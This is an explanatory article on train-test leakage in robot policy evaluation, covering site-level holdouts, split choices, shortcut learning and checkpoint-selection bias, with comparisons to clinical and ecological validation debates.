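# Train-test leakage when robots are trained and tested at the same sites

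## What does it mean to train and test robots at the same sites?

A robot policy is a learned program that turns a robot's camera images, sensor readings and instructions into actions. Developers train policies on recordings of robots at work, and often test them in the same warehouses, factories or homes where the recordings were made. This can cause train-test leakage, in which training gives the policy information about the test cases that it would not have in the use the score is meant to predict. The score is then usually too high.

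An imaginary operator has robots in twelve warehouses that move items from bins into boxes. Each warehouse has supplied 1,000 recordings. The operator sets aside a random tenth of all the recordings and trains one policy on the rest. Its engineers then run the policy in live trials that resemble the recordings they set aside, with the same buildings, bins and kinds of item, and the robots succeed 95% of the time. A company with a thirteenth warehouse asks how well the robots would do there, and the sales team answers 95%. The engineers measured that figure correctly in the first twelve buildings, but nobody has tested the policy in a building that supplied no training data.

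### Policies, episodes and fleets

Roboticists write a policy as a probability distribution. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) writes it as π(*a* | *o*, *l*), the probability of each action *a* given one or more recent observations *o* and a language instruction *l*. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers usually build a VLA by taking a model that has already learned from images and text and training it further on robot data so that it outputs movements. A VLA typically outputs a short run of future actions at once. The one that the company Physical Intelligence describes in *π0.5* (2025) outputs 50 steps, enough for one second of motion.

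An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, by a human operator or by the robot itself. It consists of frames, each with camera images and the corresponding action. An eight-second pick recorded at 30 frames per second has 240 frames.

A site is a physical place with its own layout, equipment, objects and staff, such as a warehouse, home or hospital. For a given policy, a site is seen if any of the training data came from it and held-out if none did. The operator's twelve warehouses are all seen sites.

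A fleet is a group of robots whose operator pools their experience, often across many sites. Pooling makes possible what the industry calls a data flywheel. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, describe the loop: deployed robots generate experience, the shared policy improves on it, and the operator sends the improved policy back out to collect more. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey, writes one turn of the loop in symbols. Leaving out the simulator, it comes to:

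- *D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ ∪ Curate(Collect(πₖ))
- πₖ₊₁ = Accept(candidate, πₖ; *E*)

Here *D*ₖ is the training data so far and πₖ is the current policy. The operator trains a candidate policy on the enlarged data and accepts it only if it beats πₖ on *E*, an evaluation set from conditions never used in training.

*E* is hard to maintain because every warehouse that joins the fleet starts sending data and becomes a seen site after one turn of the loop. Unless the operator deliberately holds some sites out, the only unseen ones will soon be those of customers it has not signed yet. A later section covers what operators of real flywheels hold back.

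### Why one place serves for both

Robot data is slow to collect. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely while the system records what it senses and does, so each hour of data takes an hour of both the robot's and the operator's time. The Shanghai survey gives the example of DROID, an open dataset of 76,000 episodes that 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year gathering. It also cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg's estimate that the largest teleoperation datasets hold about one year of robot experience, while a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a vision-language model.

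Warehouse data is even scarcer. According to *Cortex 2.0* (2026), which describes an industrial robot system, few public datasets capture warehouse conditions and many production datasets are private. The system's developers add recordings from their own deployments to the public data. A company that does this gets its most relevant training data from its customers' buildings.

Tests cost money too. Each real trial needs a robot, and *X2Real* (2026) notes that people often have to set up the scene, reset it afterwards, watch for danger and judge the outcome. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate takes about 100 real trials, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Few teams run that many for each number they publish. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the common range in manipulation research at 10 to 60 trials,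 and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats 100 as a strict budget for evaluating a policy. Once a team has installed a robot, cameras and safety equipment at one site, it is cheapest to run the next trial there.

In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) recorded training data and tested robots at the same work cell in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. After rehearsing at a mock cell in a Siemens laboratory, they had about two weeks on the factory floor to teach a pair of robot arms to put a transparent accessory bag into a cardboard package. They added light panels and fixtures to the factory cell to keep conditions steady, and recorded 2,535 episodes there, about ten hours of data. They trained a policy, tested it at that cell, studied its failures,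 recorded new episodes aimed at those failures, and trained again. A policy had to reach 70% success before they moved on to a harder round.

Test results therefore guided training throughout. This was reasonable for Siemens because the team wanted a robot for that cell and made no claim about other factories. But the same routine would be a poor way to measure how the policy performs in a second plant.

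### Training, validation and test sets

Machine-learning developers divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model to the training set and use the validation set to make choices, such as which settings to use and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to release. The test set supplies the final score, which is valid only if nobody has used that set to fit the model or make those choices.

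Developers misuse validation data more easily than training data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) observes that validation and test sets seem similar and often go through the same evaluation functions, but validation data has already shaped decisions and so cannot give an independent result. Suppose the warehouse operator keeps its twelfth warehouse out of training, tries forty checkpoints there and ships the best one. That warehouse is now a validation site, and the winning checkpoint's score there is biased upward, partly because the checkpoint may have been lucky. A site-level holdout avoids this bias by keeping all data from certain sites out of training, tuning and model selection.

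The flywheel has the same weakness. The Shanghai survey warns that if the operator accepts or rejects every new policy using the same evaluation set, the policy gradually comes to fit that set. It recommends refreshing the set from time to time and reserving a final set for reporting.

Generalization is success under conditions that were absent from training. Physical Intelligence describes several levels of generalization for household robots, from picking up an unfamiliar spoon by the handle to working out where the laundry goes in an unfamiliar house. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use. The thirteenth warehouse might have blue bins where the others have grey ones, a camera ten centimetres higher, shinier packaging and a night shift that works with half the lights off. Any of these changes could lower the success rate, or none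 might. We can't tell from the operator's 95%, because its trials included none of them.

### Leakage depends on the use

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines it as information meant only for the deployment stage becoming accessible during development. Neither definition determines which information is legitimate in a given case, because that depends on what the score is for.

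Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that tests of medical predictions from phones and wearable sensors should match the intended use. A developer who wants to diagnose new patients must test on people who are absent from the training data. To forecast the future state of a patient already under observation, the developer may train on that patient's earlier records and test on later ones. If the tool is meant to work in other clinics, the developer must test on clinics that are absent from the training data.

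In their hypothetical example, an algorithm has to detect Parkinson's disease from the walking speeds of four people, each of whom walks at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's at 0.6 and 0.2. If the developer tests on people absent from training, accuracy is roughly 50%, which is chance. If the developer splits all the records at random, accuracy is 100%, because the training set contains near-copies of each test record from the same person. The algorithm then matches speeds to people and learns nothing useful about Parkinson's.

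In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) count it as leakage when training and test samples depend on one another, for instance because they come from the same people or units, unless the claim is about a population with the same dependence. They also count it as leakage to draw test data from one location and make claims about others.

Under this rule, whether the operator's test has leakage depends on which customers the score is meant for. The operator can reasonably tell its twelve existing customers to expect 95% on next week's picks, because the policy will have data from their buildings, as it did in the test. If the operator gives the same figure to a thirteenth customer, the score has leakage, because the policy had about 900 episodes from each building where the engineers tested it and will have none from the new one.

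Who makes the mistake also matters. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish leakage from the related limitation of applying a sound result about one population to a different one. If the operator had published "95% at our twelve sites" and the customer had assumed the same rate elsewhere, the test would be sound but the customer's inference would be wrong. In practice, the customer is disappointed either way, and the remedy in both cases is to test where the claim applies.

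### The ladder of splits

Robot data is nested, with frames inside episodes, episodes inside stations, and stations inside sites. A developer can split the data into training and test sets at any of these levels, or by date or by robot, and this choice determines what conclusions a good test score can support. The table lists the splits from weakest to strongest.

| What the test set keeps apart | What a good score shows |
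|---|---|
| Random frames | The policy can fill gaps in recordings it trained on |
| Random episodes | It can repeat the task under the conditions it trained on |
| Later dates | It keeps working at seen sites as stock, lighting and equipment change |
| Other robots | It tolerates differences in calibration, camera mounting and wear between machines |
| Other stations | It works at a new workplace inside a seen site |
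| Other sites | It works in a new building of a familiar kind |
| Other cities or kinds of site | It works for customers unlike the present ones |

The lowest level, testing on held-out recorded frames, is weaker than it sounds. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the frames, about 99% of the test frames have a training frame immediately before or after them. At 30 frames a second, the robot hardly moves between the two. Researchers who know this hold out whole episodes. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) held out 44 of its 442 episodes so that neighbouring frames could not end up in both the training and test sets. A test on recorded frames also measures only how closely the policy's actions match the recorded ones. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey with the same title as the Shanghai one, caution that a low error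 on this measure does not guarantee success once the robot drifts from the recorded path.

The operator's random tenth is on the second rung. Gao and colleagues state that results at that rung, from new episodes in the same kitchen with the same objects and camera setup, do not establish generalization beyond those conditions. The thirteenth customer needs a score from the sixth rung, and from the seventh if its building is a cold store and the other twelve are not.

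The splits are ordered only roughly by strength, because new dates, new robots and new stations are different kinds of change. A policy could cope with a new robot but fail when the Christmas stock arrives. A new site ranks above these because it usually brings all three changes at once. A developer can also combine splits, for example by testing at held-out warehouses only on dates after the last training episode.

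A train-test split that separates sites can still leak through earlier training. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has usually learned from a large, mixed dataset before an operator adapts it, and Gao and colleagues ask evaluators to account for overlap in that data as well as in later fine-tuning and checkpoint selection. If the robot's maker already trained the base model on recordings from the test warehouse, leaving that warehouse out of fine-tuning does not make it a held-out site.

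The other is resemblance between sites. Several engineers interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) counted very similar data, as well as identical data, as leakage. A retail chain may build its warehouses to one plan, with the same shelving, bins and lamps. Holding out one of these warehouses satisfies the definition of a held-out site, but the score may still be a poor guide to how the robot will perform for a customer with different shelves.

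## When is a training site the right place to test?

An operator can use the success rate from a test at the training sites to predict how its policy will do there next month. The rate is a poor guide to how the policy will do at a new site or a new kind of site. People who disagree about testing often have different predictions in mind.

### Three questions for twelve warehouses

The operator's existing customers want to know how well the policy will work in their buildings next month, so the operator should split its data by date. It could train on everything up to the end of September and test in October in the same twelve buildings. This matches actual use, where the policy has data from every building but none from the coming month. Holding out a building would be a mistake here, because the policy would be tested without data it will have in use, and its score would probably be too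 low.

The thirteenth customer needs a test in buildings that supplied no data. The operator can use leave-one-site-out testing, which means training the policy twelve times, leaving out a different warehouse each time, then testing each version in the warehouse it missed and averaging the results. The spread of the twelve scores matters as much as the average. The thirteenth customer can be fairly confident in the average if the scores run from 88% to 92%, but it is of very little use if they run from 40% to 95%.

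Suppose the next customer runs a cold store, where frost forms on the packaging and cameras fog up. If three of the twelve warehouses are cold stores, the operator can train on the other nine and test on those three. If none is, no way of dividing the data will help, and the operator has to run trials in a cold store or admit that it doesn't know how well the robots will work there. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, make the same point about maps of variables such as soil nematodes. Researchers can test predictions far from their field samples only if some samples lie far from the others, which isn't the case when they all come from one cluster.

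Randomly splitting episodes into training and test sets gives a poor estimate of performance even for existing customers, partly because neighbouring episodes are near-duplicates. A teleoperator might record 50 picks in an afternoon, all from one bin of shampoo bottles under the same lamps. Holding out a random tenth of the episodes puts about five of those picks in the test set and 45 in training, so the test picks resemble the training data much more closely than next month's picks will.

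The other reason is that sites change, and a random split draws its test episodes from the same weeks as the training episodes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of such change. EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its predictions for Great Britain and Ireland became less accurate as the patients and the surgery changed. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 the same formula predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%.

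The engineers' 95% figure has both weaknesses, because they modelled their live trials on randomly chosen recordings. It is probably too high for December, when the Christmas stock is in.

### The case against demanding outside tests

Medical researchers have argued about this for longer than robotics researchers have. They call a test on patients from the institutions that supplied the training data internal validation, and a test on patients from other institutions external validation. Many journals ask for external results before publishing. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that this demand is often misplaced.

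Their argument starts from what clinical models learn. Many patients who die in intensive care do so after doctors stop treatment, so a model that predicts deaths is largely predicting which patients will have treatment stopped. That depends partly on local habits, which are useful information that a model can't exploit if it has to work everywhere. Futoma and colleagues therefore argue that the demand for universal rules often gives hospitals a system that is mediocre in many places instead of strong in one. An intensive-care study, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, provides some evidence for this. It found that simple models trained only on a hospital's own data often beat complex models trained elsewhere.

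The last premise is about what a hospital needs to know. Futoma and colleagues imagine that hospital A builds a system to spot patients at risk of a contagious infection, and a forward-looking study there shows that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the system, but it performs badly there because A had a programme restricting antibiotic use and B did not. They ask whether A should stop using the system and answer "Of course not", since A's patients benefit from it however it performs at B.

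Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, add that researchers tend to pick outside datasets because they are available, and that passing on one or two of them is little evidence that a model will work at the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The results varied so much that the number of deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number the model predicts.

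Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep testing it afterwards. The hospital first tests the model on its historical records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording predictions without showing them to doctors. It compares those predictions with what happened and fine-tunes the model on the data from that period. Co-author Nigam Shah had already proposed in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that hospitals share recipes for building local models instead of expecting a single model to work everywhere.

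### Where the argument stops

Much of this argument is right, and it applies to robots. An operator that sells only to its existing twelve customers doesn't need to prove that its policy works in a thirteenth building. But the argument applies more narrowly than the word "replaced" suggests.

Futoma and colleagues say that any system in clinical use must at least keep working over time where it was built, but they concede that only data from several centres can show whether a model transfers to a new institution. They suggest that one hospital's system might also work at a neighbouring hospital with similar practices, but say this would have to be checked. Their argument therefore doesn't justify a sales team quoting a same-site score to a new customer. *From bedside to bench*, a review of clinical prediction tools, calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the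 setting that produced it.

A test at the customer's own site is the best evidence about that site, but it usually comes after the customer has chosen a supplier and let the robots in. Until then, the customer can only go by how the policy performed at other sites that were new to it. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing across many locations during development, testing locally before use, and then monitoring. That seems the better advice, because these tests inform different decisions.

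Local testing also takes money and skill. According to a University of Minnesota summary of a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, 61% of US hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% evaluated them for bias. Richer hospitals did so more often, while poorer ones tended to buy models off the shelf. A small warehouse that leases two robots is unlikely to run a hundred trials of its own. If nobody has tested the policy at unfamiliar sites before the robots arrive, the warehouse will probably use it without any relevant test.

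Hospital B's bad experience also helped hospital A, because it revealed that the system relied on the antibiotic programme, which A might one day end. Futoma and colleagues say that A should know to update its system if that happens, but A could easily have missed the dependence if B had never tried the system. A failure at another site can show an operator which change at its own site would break its policy.

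Two of the premises also fit robots less well than hospitals. Much of what makes a hospital different never appears in the patient's record, whereas many differences between warehouses, such as the bins, shelves and lamps, are visible to the robot's camera. A policy could therefore, in principle, handle new warehouses without doing worse at the old ones. Later sections look at whether current policies do. The second premise concerns silent mode. A hospital can compare a silent prediction with what happened to the patient, but a robot has to move its arm before anyone can see whether it drops the bottle, so a silent trial of a robot policy has the same weakness as a test on recorded frames.

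### The same dispute among mapmakers

Ecologists have had a similar dispute, and simulations make theirs easier to settle. To map how much wood a forest holds, they measure trees in scattered plots, train a model to predict biomass from satellite images and climate data, and apply it to unmeasured areas.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tested a model of forest biomass using inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa, averaged over one-kilometre squares. When they held out squares at random, R² (here the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass) was 0.53. When they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error was then 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82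 they got by predicting the average everywhere.

In a further test, they removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. R² was 0.50 with none removed, about 0.15 at 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. A model trained on latitude and longitude alone did about as well as the one using satellite and climate data. Most of the original model's score came from nearby squares with similar forest.

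Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued against this remedy in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so that they could calculate any model's real error over the whole area. They then sampled 500 squares from the map, trained a model on them, estimated its error in several ways and compared each estimate with the real error, repeating this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. When the training squares were scattered across the region, holding out squares at random gave almost exactly the right error, while the spatial methods overestimated it. When the training squares were clustered, holding out squares at random underestimated the error. Only testing on a fresh random sample of locations from the whole area was accurate every time.

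Their explanation is that most places on a well-sampled map have a training square nearby, while spatial cross-validation tests only places that do not. Roberts et al. (2017) had already warned that holding out blocks of data can force a model to extrapolate, and so can overstate its error in conditions similar to its training data. Ploton and colleagues had partly guarded against this in the exclusion-zone test by discarding any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data.

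Both groups can be right because they measured different things. Ploton and colleagues measured how well the model predicts far from its data. Wadoux and colleagues were interested in a map's average accuracy over the region it covers, which depends on how much of that region lies near a training square. The central African plots came from logging concessions with large unsampled areas between them, so the random score was misleading there, though it would have been fine in an evenly sampled region.

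Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reran the Amazon simulation using a split in which the test points lay about as far from their nearest training points as the places on the map did. This gave reliable estimates for scattered, uneven and clustered samples. But when the model had to predict an entirely separate region, even the matched split overestimated how well the model performed.

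Robot data is extremely clustered, with, for example, a thousand episodes from each of twelve buildings and none from anywhere else. If the policy will be used only in those twelve buildings, Wadoux and colleagues' objection holds, and leaving buildings out of training makes the policy look worse than customers will find it. If it will be used in every warehouse in the country, their clustered simulation suggests that a random split will make it look too good. Many operators are between these cases. Suppose the policy succeeds 95% of the time at existing sites and 75% at new ones, and the operator expects a fifth of next year's picks to be at new sites. The overall success rate is then 91%, which is too low for existing sites and too high for new ones.

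A robot operator could also adapt the remedy that Wadoux and colleagues prefer by listing all the buildings it hopes to serve, drawing some at random and running trials there. This would be expensive, and the owners who agreed to take part might not be typical.

### Four hard cases

The simplest case for testing at a training site is a robot that will only ever work in one factory, like the one in the Siemens packing cell in Erlangen. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, agree with Saeb and colleagues that a test should match the intended use. If a clinical prediction model is intended for only one hospital in Manchester, they see little to gain from testing it elsewhere, provided the internal test is thorough. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* similarly calls journals' refusal to publish without external validation "outdated and misinformed",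 partly because it pushes researchers to test on whatever outside data they can find.

The factory still needs a test on later dates, with trials that nobody used to choose between versions of the policy. Sperrin and colleagues point out that people always use a model after testing it, so there is a gap in time even when the site is the same. The consequences of failure matter too. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review of models for surgical patients, says that a good local result should not automatically justify use at the bedside.

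If the factory later rearranges its line, the layout and perhaps the lighting will change, and the site will effectively be new to the policy. If the line has moved before, the engineers can train on data from before the move and test on data from after it. If it has never moved, they can't use the factory's own data to estimate how the policy would cope. The nearest substitute is then a score from a different factory, which may be too pessimistic because rearranging the line doesn't change the products or the robot. Either way, the factory should test again before restarting the line. Recurring local validation is best suited to this situation.

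Many suppliers fine-tune the policy at each new customer's site before launch. A strict site-level holdout then understates the performance the customer will get, because the policy will have been trained on some local data by the time it starts work. The test should copy the onboarding process. An operator with twelve warehouses can train on eleven, fine-tune on as many episodes from the twelfth as a new customer would normally supply, perhaps the first 200, and test there on later dates. Repeating this for each warehouse tests the training procedure that a thirteenth customer would get. Futoma and colleagues make a similar point when they say that hospital B could reuse hospital A's method with its own data. The operator should also record the score before fine-tuning to show how much the result depends on the customer's data, which matters to a customer who can supply only 50 episodes.

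A safety claim to the public needs the most demanding test. If a company announces that its robots are safe around people, the public will assume this includes buildings the company has not entered yet, and the people in those buildings have no chance to run their own trials first. Testing after installation is not enough, because it would expose staff to the robot before the company knew whether it was safe there. The company therefore needs results from held-out sites, including sites unlike its present ones, and should publish the worst of them. Meyer and Pebesma note that a single accuracy figure for a world map hides the differences between continents, and an average over twelve warehouses could likewise hide one where the robot regularly fails to stop for people. Van Calster and colleagues add that even good results at dozens of locations would not guarantee good results at the next.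 A company that has tested only in its twelve existing buildings can still say that its robots have a good record there.

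## How does a policy come to rely on a site it has seen?

A policy can score 95% in the operator's twelve warehouses because it has learned those buildings as well as how to pick. This can happen in seven ways. Three depend on the recordings: the policy can replay movements stored for a familiar view, use the background to work out which task it faces, or meet the same objects, fixtures, robots and staff again. Two depend on the engineers, who may choose checkpoints by their scores at the test site, or record new episodes wherever a test went wrong and then test there again. In the other two, the site's data reaches the policy indirectly, through a base model that another company trained or a simulator built from scans of the building.

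### Replaying stored movements

Suppose one station in the fourth warehouse has a bin bolted to a bench and a camera fixed above it, and teleoperators have recorded 80 picks there. Almost any new bottle will lie within a centimetre or two of where a teleoperator picked an earlier one. A program could find the recorded image closest to the current one, repeat the movement that followed it, and usually succeed. In a building where the bins stand ten centimetres higher, the same movement would drive the gripper into the bottle.

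He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that diffusion policies, a popular kind of policy, work much like this when they have little training data. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps, guided by the camera images, until a short sequence of movements remains. Developers typically train one on 50 to 200 demonstrations, though the network often has more than 100 million parameters, and they keep training after the error on unseen demonstrations has begun to rise. In most of machine learning, that is a sign of overfitting and the finished model performs badly, but robots tend to perform better.

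To find out why, He and colleagues trained a policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one at each of 30 positions spread evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. They then placed the cup between the training positions, slid it through the empty square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, added objects such as tape and a hammer, and changed the shadows. In the most extreme tests they replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. Each time they compared the robot's path with the recorded ones, using a similarity score:

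- *S* = 1 − (distance from the robot's path to the nearest recorded path) / (distance from that recorded path to the second nearest)

The score is 1 if the robot exactly repeats a recorded path and 0.5 if it moves halfway between two recorded paths. A policy that had learned to adjust its reach should score about 0.5 when the cup is midway between two training positions. The scores stayed close to 1, even with the cat and the dog. The score measures only repetition, not whether the path was right for the cup's position, and the policy retrieved the wrong path in two of seven altered scenes.

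They also built a policy that explicitly looks up recorded movements. An image encoder turns each recorded moment into a short list of numbers, and at run time the program finds the stored list nearest to the current scene's and replays its movement. On the training positions, this matched the diffusion policy's 100% success with about a three-hundredth of the computing time and less than a hundredth of the memory. It could also flag scenes too far from anything stored, which the diffusion policy could not do.

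All of this evidence comes from one grasping task with very little data. *Behavioral Denoising* (2026) draws a weaker conclusion from it, that in some regimes a diffusion policy's output is a weighted combination of demonstrated actions. He and colleagues expect that much larger datasets may produce real generalization, but a fleet with a lot of data overall can still have little at any one spot. If a warehouse's 1,000 episodes are spread evenly across fifty stations, each station has only 20.

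A policy can recall a recorded movement from the arm's joint readings, as it can from a familiar image. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) found that policies given these readings overfit to the recorded trajectories. The paper instead tested a policy that used only wide-angle wrist cameras and output movements relative to the gripper's current position. In real-world tasks, average success rose from 0% to 85% at heights absent from training, and from 6% to 64% when the change was horizontal. A policy that depends on joint readings could therefore pass every test at benches of a familiar height and still fail at other heights.

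Training on a small area also helps mainly in that area. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a policy trained on 43 demonstrations inside a small taped region succeeded in 10 of 10 trials there, while an earlier policy trained on 51 demonstrations spread over a wider area succeeded in 8 of 20. The small-region policy succeeded in only 28 of 47 trials when the robot ran in a continuous loop instead of starting from positions set by hand.

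### Recognizing the site

Suppose the fourth warehouse has a green floor and ships shampoo, and the seventh has a grey floor and ships boxed batteries. The robot should choose its grasp from the item and the instruction, but floor colour predicts the right grasp just as well in the training data, so the network may learn to use that instead. A cue that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere is called a shortcut. Trials in the same two warehouses won't reveal it, because the floor and the product still go together. If the thirteenth warehouse ships batteries over a green floor, the robot may use the grasp it learned for shampoo bottles. Driving policies can similarly memorize a city's road map, and models that read X-rays can identify the hospital from the image.

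*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied how such correlations get into large robot datasets. It examined 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. Each collection was far less varied than the image datasets used to train vision models, because a laboratory can't easily change its rooms or camera positions between episodes. The collections also barely overlapped. When plotted, their images formed separate clusters, whereas those from the image datasets intermingled.

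Their theory divides what the robot observes into task-relevant factors *u*, such as the object's position and the instruction, and irrelevant factors *v*, such as the background and viewpoint. A shortcut becomes possible when *u* and *v* are not independent in the training data. Xing and colleagues measure the link with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if knowing *v* reveals nothing about *u* and 1 if it reveals everything. For two equally large collections that share no values of either factor, and within which *u* and *v* are independent, it comes to:

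- *Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 4 / (*C* + 4)

*C* is the total variety inside the two collections, measured as the entropy of *u* plus the entropy of *v*, in bits, summed over both collections. A factor with one possible value has an entropy of 0 bits, one with four equally common values has 2, and one with eight has 3.

With one product and one background in each warehouse, *C* is 0 and *Ī* is 1, so the background fully identifies the product. If each warehouse instead handles eight products against four backgrounds, *C* is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 and *Ī* falls to about 0.29. The background still identifies the warehouse, but this only narrows sixteen products to eight, and the policy has to use the item or the instruction to choose among them. Sharing products and backgrounds between the warehouses also weakens the link between background and product. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on *Ī* that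 falls as the overlap grows and reaches zero when the warehouses share all their products and backgrounds.

They tested this in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Each training set had two halves, each with its own range of camera viewpoints and its own object positions. They then tested each policy with the viewpoints from one half and the object positions from the other. A policy that had learned the task would go to the object, while one that relied on the viewpoint would go where objects had been when it trained with that view. They tried three models, including π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets.

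When each half covered a narrow range of viewpoints and the two ranges were far apart, the models relied completely on viewpoint and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. As Xing and colleagues widened the ranges or moved them closer together, the models first relied on viewpoint less and then began to succeed. Adding object positions to each half also helped the two models that take language instructions, but not the third, a diffusion policy with no language input, perhaps because it had to identify the relevant object from the image alone.

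More variety sometimes made performance worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on the swapped pairings dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task. The same thing could easily happen with a warehouse fleet. If every customer has its own floor and its own catalogue, each new site adds variety to the data but also another floor that identifies a product range.

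Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two cameras, recording one object and its instruction from the first viewpoint and a different object from the second. When they swapped the pairings, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the task that belonged to the viewpoint. They tried two remedies:

| Training data | Shortcut degree (0 is none) | Success on swapped pairings |
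|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object recorded from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images showing each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object linked the two halves. A fleet operator could do the same by recording the same few products in all twelve warehouses. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues edited images to swap objects between scenes, which cut the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. These experiments were small and had correlations built in on purpose. Xing and colleagues say they did not identify which cues policies pick up from the full million episodes.

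A policy can also use the background to work out where the camera is. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built two versions of six simulated tasks, both with varying camera positions. The robot, table and floor kept the same arrangement in one version and changed arrangement in the other. A standard policy did worse on all six tasks when the arrangement changed. When it was fixed, the policy could infer the camera's position relative to the arm from the table edge and floor pattern. Supplying that position directly raised success on every task, from 34% to 61% on one lifting task but by only one point on another. In a warehouse, a policy could use a bench in the same way as long as the bench stayed in place.

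### Meeting the same objects, robots and people

A seen site can also be an easier place to work. Say the robot in bay 6 has a slightly bent camera mount and a worn left finger, and the training data includes hundreds of episodes from that camera and that finger. The bins come from one manufacturer and the shampoo always has the same cap. Staff have learned to set the totes square to the line because the robot then drops fewer bottles, and the teleoperators who recorded the data still handle the difficult picks. The policy is then using the right information and will keep doing well in bay 6, but it will have none of these advantages in the thirteenth warehouse.

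Published comparisons often keep these conditions fixed on purpose. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) compares LingBot-VLA, the model it presents, with three rivals. All four were fine-tuned on the same 130 demonstrations per task, then tested in 15 trials per task on each robot. The robots were the same ones that had collected the demonstrations, and the surroundings were kept constant. This is a sensible way to rank the models because all four have the same advantage. The paper says that randomizing object positions ensures a test of "generalization rather than memorization". That is true for positions, but the test can't show how any of the four would do on a robot with a different camera mount.

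### Choosing checkpoints on the test site

Training a policy produces dozens of checkpoints, and engineers have to pick one. Error on held-out recordings, called validation error, is a poor guide for robots, although it is quick to measure and is the usual way to choose in most of machine learning. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the best policy on one simulated task succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the policy with the lowest validation error.

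*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested whether a policy's error on held-out demonstrations predicts its success on a real, low-cost arm that had to put a ball in a basket. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints from four kinds of policy on 25 held-out demonstrations, then compared the scores with 930 real trials. Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but only because both improved with more training episodes. Among models trained on the same episodes, error did not predict which would work better. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, because in 96% of its trials the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal that failure, since the person who recorded them always moved the arm. For one of the other policies, error predicted success well once Cowling counted only the trials in which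 the arm started moving.

Engineers have good reason to choose checkpoints by running the robot, usually at the site where they will later report its score. Suppose they give 25 trials to each of forty checkpoints, all with a true success rate of 80%. By luck alone, the best of the forty will score about 95% on average. This gain from luck disappears if they run new trials with the winner, even in the same building.

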